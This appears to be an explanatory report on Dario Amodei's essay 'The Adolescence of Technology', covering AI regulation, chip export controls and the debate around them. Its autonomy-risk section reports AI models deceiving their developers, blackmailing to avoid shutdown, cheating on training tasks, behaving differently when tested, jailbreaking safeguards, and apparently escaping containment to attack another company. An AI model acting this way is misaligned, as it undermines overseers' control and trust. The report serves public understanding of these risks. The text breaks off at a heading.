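# The policy proposals of Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" and how they were received

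## What does the essay say, and how does it want AI risk discussed?

"The Adolescence of Technology" is an essay of about 20,000 words on the risks of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) and what companies and governments should do about them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, posted it on his personal website on 26 January 2026. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and moved into AI in 2014. He worked at Baidu and Google Brain before joining OpenAI, where he rose to vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff.

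The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. In Amodei's view, humanity is at that stage now (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, his *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) had described what might follow, with AI speeding up progress in physical health, mental health, the fight against poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In that earlier essay he denied being a pessimist or "doomer". He explained that he usually talked about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could still change the odds of harm.

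Axios, which had an advance copy, introduced the essay in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a sequel meant to jar readers and provoke a public debate. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), pointed out that Amodei had warned for years about bioweapons, loss of control, job losses and concentrated power. The January warnings were sometimes starker and sometimes came with shorter timelines, but Kahn thought the remedies were the most newsworthy part.

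### What "powerful AI" means, and when it might come

Amodei dislikes the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He repeats his 2024 definition, which has six parts:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
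- It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work through it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
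- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may hold them up.
- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate on one, as people do.

His shorthand for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such a system could be as little as one to two years away. In 2024 he had thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Much of his confidence rested on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He noted that three years earlier, AI had struggled with elementary arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, but now some of the strongest engineers he had met were giving it almost all their coding.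 If this decade-long trend continued, he argued, AI would surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. He suspected that progress would be even faster, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up the development of new AI systems. He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next without human help in only one or two years.

Amodei hedged these forecasts. He said the trend might stop, and he gave only a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years, though a "very strong chance" in the next few. As a sign of progress, he cited METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, which was short of the days or weeks in his definition of powerful AI. He also separated the technology's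 arrival from its effects, so he could expect AI more capable than everyone in one to two years but allow one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Amodei's record as a forecaster was mixed. Early in 2025 he said that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found that this was largely true at Anthropic by January 2026, but that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. Amodei's prediction about AI building AI has fared better. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was building AI.

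### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei sorts the dangers by asking the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. Each of them is more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and thinks ten times as fast as other people. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect, since the AI "citizens" could be anything from perfectly obedient to alien in their motives. He still thinks a competent adviser would call the country perhaps the gravest security threat in a century or more. The essay gives a chapter to each of the five worries the adviser would have.

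The country might have hostile aims of its own and the means to impose them. Amodei calls these autonomy risks.

Even if AI systems obey their users, terrorists and disturbed individuals could use them to kill, a risk Amodei calls misuse for destruction. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he argues that one person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. An AI system that coaches an average person through weeks of laboratory work would give the loner a virologist's ability. Biology worries him most, because an attack could kill millions and defence is difficult. AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen, but they are much less likely to kill, and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. He thinks the best objection is that most disturbed people lack the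 patience for a project of several months, but he calls that flimsy protection. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come the moment one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, given the millions of people who could attempt one.

A government or company that controlled the whole country of geniuses could go further and seize power. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei lists four tools that would weaken this limit: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that reads and interprets all electronic communication, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" to advise on strategy. He ranks the actors he fears, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI companies.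 He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" to warn about AI companies as the head of one.

Even a peaceful country of geniuses could disrupt the economy by putting masses of people out of work and concentrating wealth in a few hands. The last chapter, on indirect effects, covers other shocks from compressing a century of progress into a decade. Amodei's examples include drastic changes to human biology, people who let an AI system direct their every move, and the loss of a sense of purpose. He lists defences against the other four dangers, but for indirect effects he mostly hopes that trustworthy AI will help people see the problems coming.

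Reducing one danger can also worsen another. Building AI slowly and carefully makes it harder for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. The tools democracies use to hold off an autocracy can also be used against their own citizens, and an overreaction to bioterrorism could produce a surveillance state.

### Three rules for the debate

Amodei first sets three rules for discussing these dangers: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible.

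Amodei defines doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly as a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Many of the people he seems to have in mind reject the label. His rule against doomerism draws on his view of recent history. Many people had thought soberly about AI risk for years, he writes, but when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, less sensible people became the most prominent, often with the help of sensationalist social media accounts. They used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and the backlash left the subject polarised and gridlocked. By 2025–2026, he argues, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. His 2024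 essay made a similar objection to people who talk about advanced AI like prophets of salvation.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained the same period more by missing knowledge than by bad messengers. He wrote that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone who looked only at what it could do then. Anthropic itself expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Laws written early could therefore easily have missed the real dangers, but by June Amodei thought the risks had arrived.

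Acknowledging uncertainty means admitting that AI may advance far more slowly than Amodei expects, that some or all of the risks may never materialise, and that there may be others he has not considered. This uncertainty is also why he wants intervention to be surgical. He calls voluntary action by companies "a no-brainer" but is more cautious about laws, because they can destroy economic value and they bind people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. Regulation also often backfires, especially when the technology changes fast. He therefore wants rules that are as simple as possible, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden needed. In January he proposed starting with laws that make developers disclose their safety work. He saw a "decent chance" that much stronger action would become necessary, but first wanted better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough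 detail to write rules against it. He also wanted people to look for that evidence honestly enough to find signs of safety as well.

Semafor summed up the essay as a warning against both doomerism and dismissiveness, and Amodei criticizes dismissiveness just as strongly. He writes that it would be absurd to shrug at a country of geniuses, yet many US policymakers seemed to be doing so, and some denied that AI carried any risks. The public was more worried, and he thought it was right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about AI's water use. He answers the recurring claim that AI is "hitting a wall" by saying that opinion swings between disappointment and excitement every few months while the underlying abilities rise smoothly.

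Amodei's fullest reply to sceptics concerns bioweapons. In 2023 they said that language models added nothing to what people could find on Google. He says that by the end of that year models were clearly providing more than Google could for some steps, and sceptics then objected that models offered theory but not practical help from start to finish. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks most such objections come from underestimating how fast the technology improves. He also sees a financial motive for playing down the risks, since AI could generate trillions of dollars a year, which makes it hard for a society to impose any restraint.

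### The argument about autonomy risks

Amodei considers it clear that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Having no bodies would not stop it, since it could commandeer robots or pay people. People disagree about whether it would ever choose to take over, and he rejects two confident answers.

One view Amodei disputes is that AI does what its makers train it to do, so it has no more reason to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner has. He attributes it to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. Amodei cites several years of evidence that AI systems are hard to predict and control. Developers have seen obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating on tests. He says training an AI system is closer to growing something than to building it.

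Amodei disputes the opposite answer, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In that argument, developers train a model to reach many goals in many settings, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns a general tendency to gain power, or a way of reasoning that leads there, and carries it into the real world at humanity's expense. He objects that proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof, and that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong. He says this one assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike "personas" from the text they are first trained on, and that later training seems to select among these more than it installs a new goal.

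He then defends a weaker claim, that AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive. His argument doesn't depend on exactly how this would happen. He argues that the mixture of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" is plausible and is enough for existential danger. A model might absorb the plot of the many stories in which machines rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves extinction for the way it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat every other player. It could even crave power as a character trait, like a villain in fiction, without reasoning its way to that goal.

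Amodei cites Anthropic's own tests as evidence. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown switch, and models from other major developers often did the same. In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but placed it in real training environments where it could. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved this by telling it to cheat because doing so would help them understand the environments.

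Some critics call such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in hindsight. Others expect well-behaved AI systems to restrain bad ones, but he points out that training methods are common across the industry, so many systems could fail in the same way at once. He also does not trust testing before release to catch the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected during some tests that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. He concludes that misalignment, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers did not intend, is not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but is a real risk with a measurable probability.

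### Why he thought AI could not be stopped

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI comes almost spontaneously from the right combination of data and computation, so if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to hold back, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means to enforce a deal.

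Amodei did think a "slight moderation" in AI development was possible. Democracies could gain a few years' lead by denying autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. He expected the lead to last only a few years because autocracies would eventually make their own chips.

Amodei has since changed half of this position. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he continued to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026).

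## What does it ask of AI companies and their regulators?

Amodei asks AI companies to adopt several safeguards voluntarily, and asks governments to begin with laws that require leading developers to disclose their safety work. His company, Anthropic, already used the safeguards he describes, so he is largely asking competitors to match it.

### The safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document of values and principles. In the later part of training, which shapes how a model behaves, Claude reads the constitution and keeps it in mind during every task. The version Anthropic published shortly before the essay contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Most of it explains principles and the reasons for them, and describes the character Claude should have. Amodei prefers this to a long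 list of rules because millions of people talk to Claude about more subjects than any list could cover.

The constitution is meant to stop a model from settling into a bad character, as Claude did in the experiment where it cheated and then turned destructive. Models pick up personas from their training text, so Anthropic gives Claude a good one to imitate. Amodei thought it was a feasible goal for 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the constitution's spirit. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the constitutional approach the best currently available, but did not think it would be enough by itself in the long run.

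Training can fail unnoticed, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation no one has tried. Interpretability researchers try to catch such failures by studying a model's internal workings. At Anthropic, they can identify tens of millions of "features", patterns inside Claude's neural network that match ideas people would recognise, and can change Claude's behaviour by activating some of them. They have also traced the steps by which Claude finds a rhyme or works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before releasing a model, they use these methods to look for deception, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently under test. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding the part that will soon break. Mowshowitz agrees that interpretability is useful, but warns that developers could overestimate how much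 they know.

Some problems appear only once people use a model. Amodei therefore wants companies to monitor their models in use, both internally and among customers, and to publish the problems they find. Anthropic publishes a "system card", often hundreds of pages long, on the abilities and risks of each new model. When one company reports a fault, such as Claude's tendency to blackmail, others can look for it in their own models.

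Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with bioweapons, but people can "jailbreak" any model, or trick it into ignoring its training. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run a classifier, a separate model that detects and blocks answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei says it has generally held up well against sophisticated attacks. People sometimes think they have beaten it when they extract a single piece of information, but he says it is meant to stop a model from coaching someone through weeks or months of obscure steps. Mowshowitz thinks people can get around any classifier, but that making it annoying enough to do so will stop most attackers for now.

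### Why companies might drop them

For some Anthropic models, classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of inference, which means running a trained model for its users. A company that removed its classifier would save that money, while the harm from an attack could fall on anyone. The company could then undercut competitors that kept their classifiers, and if competitors dropped theirs, it would have to follow or accept lower profits. Every company therefore has a reason to remove its classifier, although everyone would be safer if none did, a situation Amodei calls a prisoner's dilemma.

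Some developers had adopted classifiers and others had not, and none was required to keep them. Amodei named no company that had dropped one. He expected commercial competition to also discourage work on autonomy risks. Some companies had been negligent about the sexualisation of children in their models, and he doubted they would take more care over larger dangers.

In February 2026, a month after the essay, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. These commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had followed since 2023. The decision supports Amodei's argument that society can't rely on companies' promises, including Anthropic's.

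### Disclosure first, stricter rules later

Amodei concludes that only legislation can deal with the least careful companies, and he wants it to come in stages. Governments should first make every frontier developer disclose its tests, safeguards and serious incidents. If evidence of a specific danger then emerges, legislators can write narrow, binding rules against it, and very strong evidence would justify similarly strong rules.

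Amodei would not begin with detailed requirements, partly because of his rule of surgical intervention and partly because he fears "safety theater", meaning tests that waste time, make nobody safer and discredit later laws. He says Anthropic kept making this mistake in its own policy, by drawing lines that seemed important and later looked silly. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's policy. In June he added that requirements of very little value could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort.

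As examples of the first stage, he cites two state laws that Anthropic supported: California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Both deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

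Under both laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted Californian text, which requires these companies to:

- write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft
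- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously

In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei wrongly says that neither law applies at all to companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, any company that has trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. The company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a danger. Smaller companies are exempt only from the civil penalties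 for breaking the disclosure rules, and those penalties are at most $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office, paid for by large developers, to administer the law, and exempts academic research at the state's universities. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the original maximums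 as $10 million and $30 million.

### Biosecurity

In January, Amodei thought biological weapons might soon justify targeted rules, because companies were learning what governments could reasonably require of them. He didn't say what those rules should contain.

Amodei supports a law requiring companies that make genetic material to order to screen for dangerous sequences. The United States had no such federal requirement, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He thinks screening should add to safeguards on AI, not replace them.

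For outbreaks that happen anyway, he suggests early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and faster vaccine development. Governments could promise in advance to buy protective equipment at a set price in an emergency, to give suppliers a reason to stockpile it. He expects only limited help from these defences, because a disease spreads by itself while a response takes time to organise. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but sees some chance of it here because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks.

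### Too much regulation or too little?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, largely welcomed the January proposals in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), which Lawfare published on the day Amodei's essay appeared. He liked the demand for evidence because he thought many legislators were acting without any. In Utah and Washington, for example, some wanted companion chatbots to remind users that they were talking to AI, in some cases every hour. Frazier doubted that this would work and thought it might teach people to ignore more important notices. He wants AI laws to fund research into their own effects and to include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

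Frazier was less sure that revenue thresholds protect small companies. He writes that startups dispute this and that legislators should look at what companies actually experience, but he gives no figures. SB 53 places some duties on companies with little revenue, but only if they have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A startup that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under the law.

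Frazier also thinks Amodei loses sight of the difference between powerful AI and everything less capable, which Frazier calls "Boring AI". People who read only excerpts of the essay might conclude that ordinary software needs the same rules as powerful AI. Frazier would not require prior permission for most Boring AI and would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the opposite complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It calls SB 53 a good first step, but points out that no one systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The law also sets no minimum for those commitments, so a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. If a company found such a risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to act. The group also wants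 a federal agency with the power to update the rules and respond to emergencies, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

The enacted text supports most of this. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Late amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The group preferred the original RAISE Act, which, unlike the amended version, barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

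Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will ever support the second stage. He accepts disclosure as a starting point and agrees that surgical rules are usually wise, provided they do enough. But he says Anthropic used the same reasoning as a weapon against "remarkably surgical interventions", including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed. Amodei partly supports this account, having written in June that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he worried about laws being written too early. The two agree on what Anthropic argued but disagree on whether the bill deserved that criticism.

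### The move to mandatory testing

That June, Amodei did ask for the second stage. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

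Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would need an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. Congress could override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as these proposals. The framework also calls for mandatory screening of gene-synthesis orders and checks on customers who request worrying sequences.

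These proposals would fill several of the gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53. But Anthropic is more tentative about blocking releases than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. No model would have to wait for a government certificate, and Anthropic offers legislators a range of options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first. They could also allow it to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment.

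### Had the January test been met?

In January, Amodei set two conditions for going beyond disclosure: stronger evidence of concrete danger, and enough detail to write rules against it. His main evidence in June was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that it had exposed real risks to cybersecurity, with the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. That meets the first condition, but only for cyberattacks. He was still predicting the other risks, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. There is a case for testing for all four risks before any causes a disaster, but in January he wanted to wait for evidence.

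Stronger evidence on loss of control came in July, when OpenAI models escaped the closed system where researchers kept them and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

Anthropic's framework only partly meets the second condition. It is fairly exact about who must test, report and publish, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. Anthropic also concedes in it that independent evaluation is not yet a mature field. The disclosure laws had also had little time to produce the evidence Amodei wanted from them. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect. The evidence that changed his mind came mainly from Anthropic's own model.

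### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the charge before the essay appeared. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. When the June proposals came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted they would revive the accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argued that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

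Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge in August. Kahn reports that Amodei defended his company that month in a long post on X answering criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or models behind the frontier. Sacks replied that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He expected models to wait for approval while China carried on without the same constraints.

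The June thresholds support Amodei on startups, but they are less reassuring for a large company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone can download to run the model. After publication, the company could not restrict the model if an agency ordered it to. Amodei said only that the rules should leave room for these models while addressing their particular risks.

Kahn sides with Amodei. He grants that large restaurant chains find it easier than small ones to comply with food-safety rules, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But the restaurant comparison proves little about frontier AI, because the cost of computing already keeps most companies out.

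### What Washington did instead

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the federal government examine certain new models before release, though they can refuse. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in a May draft. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows. Amodei welcomed the order as a small step towards a greater role for government, but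 he wanted compulsory tests and a power to block releases.

Some members of Congress had similar ideas. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* describes a draft bill of 4 June that would require testing by large frontier developers. State legislatures had not gone that far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows AI legislation up to June 2026, found that the modest bills, which matched what companies already did, had become law, while the strictest had made little progress.

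## What does it propose on chip exports and lost jobs?

Amodei wants democracies to refuse to sell China the equipment for building powerful AI, and he asks Washington for a simple ban on chip exports to China. He also wants companies and governments to prepare for AI to take over much desk work. He suggests several ways to do this, but admits that they would only buy time.

### The case for withholding chips

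Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He says China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive in that time. He argues that democracies can build it first if they sell China no chips, chip-making machines or datacenters in the meantime.

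Building powerful AI first matters because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leading country may keep pulling further ahead. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country that had fallen behind. Powerful AI might find that country's submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. In June, Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

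Democracies could also use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. But American companies are racing each other, and a lead over China does not ease that competition. Amodei would restrain them with industry standards and regulation.

He considers export controls a great example of surgical intervention, because they are simple and seem mostly to work.

### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales often say that America wins by spreading its "tech stack", the chips and software on which other countries build their AI. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He means that the profit matters much less than what the buyer can do with the product. Unlike nuclear weapons, chips have civilian uses, such as running a hospital's software or an online shop, so the comparison works only if he is right that enough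 chips will soon give their owner decisive military power.

Some supporters of chip sales also hope that China will come to depend on American chips. Amodei replies in a footnote that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales would just help it during the years it needs to catch up. He would oppose such sales even if powerful AI were much further off.

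Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the most to lose from a ban. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

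Others think the controls have come too late to matter much. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) described a Chinese chip industry hurrying to escape Western restrictions. By August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) judged that Chinese-made chips already dominated their home market. If so, a ban would hurt China less than Amodei hopes, and Nvidia would gain less from sales there than Huang hoped. But Chinese chips could dominate the home market without being as good or as plentiful as American ones, and Amodei's argument is about frontier chips in large quantities.

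### What happened to the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

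According to figures a congressional committee released in November, the Commerce Department cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December and May, about a quarter of the number requested (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Of the cleared chips, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

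Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

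Beijing's restrictions support Amodei's claim that China cannot be made dependent on American chips. They also suggest that the Chinese government would accept a shortage of computing power now to build up its own industry, which makes it harder to know how much an American ban would slow China down.

The US government was meanwhile tightening its rules on chip exports. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries without importing them. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, announced a rule to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to datacenters that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,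 Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies in those countries are exempt from this requirement.

Congress may go further. In June Amodei endorsed two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, as a good first step. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The measures would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The government would still consider sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell, case by case. Even if the bill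 passes, it will therefore fall short of the complete ban Amodei wanted.

### Would a lead buy safety?

A lead in chips is worth little if China can steal the finished models, because copying a model's weights would let it skip the years of work the export controls were supposed to impose. AI companies would need far better security to keep out the most capable state hackers. In January Amodei did not discuss how theft would affect the lead, but in June he called for strong security standards to protect weights.

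The lead may also provide less time than he expects. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China. It could use one-fifth of that power to match China's work on making AI more capable and put the rest into safety, which would enormously increase safety research. But the most dangerous moment may come when AI systems do all the research themselves and progress is extremely fast. Cutting the computing power for that research to a fifth might then delay the next system only briefly.

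Mowshowitz and other critics object to how adversarial the essay is towards China. Amodei writes that he admires the Chinese people and singles out their government because it combines AI skill, autocracy and surveillance. But he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A government that reads this has reason to race harder and to doubt that an agreement on AI would leave it in power.

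Amodei's June proposal leaves more room for agreement. He suggests a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend each other and coordinate their safety rules, while denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit less similar countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could join only by changing how it governs.

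### Limits on democratic governments

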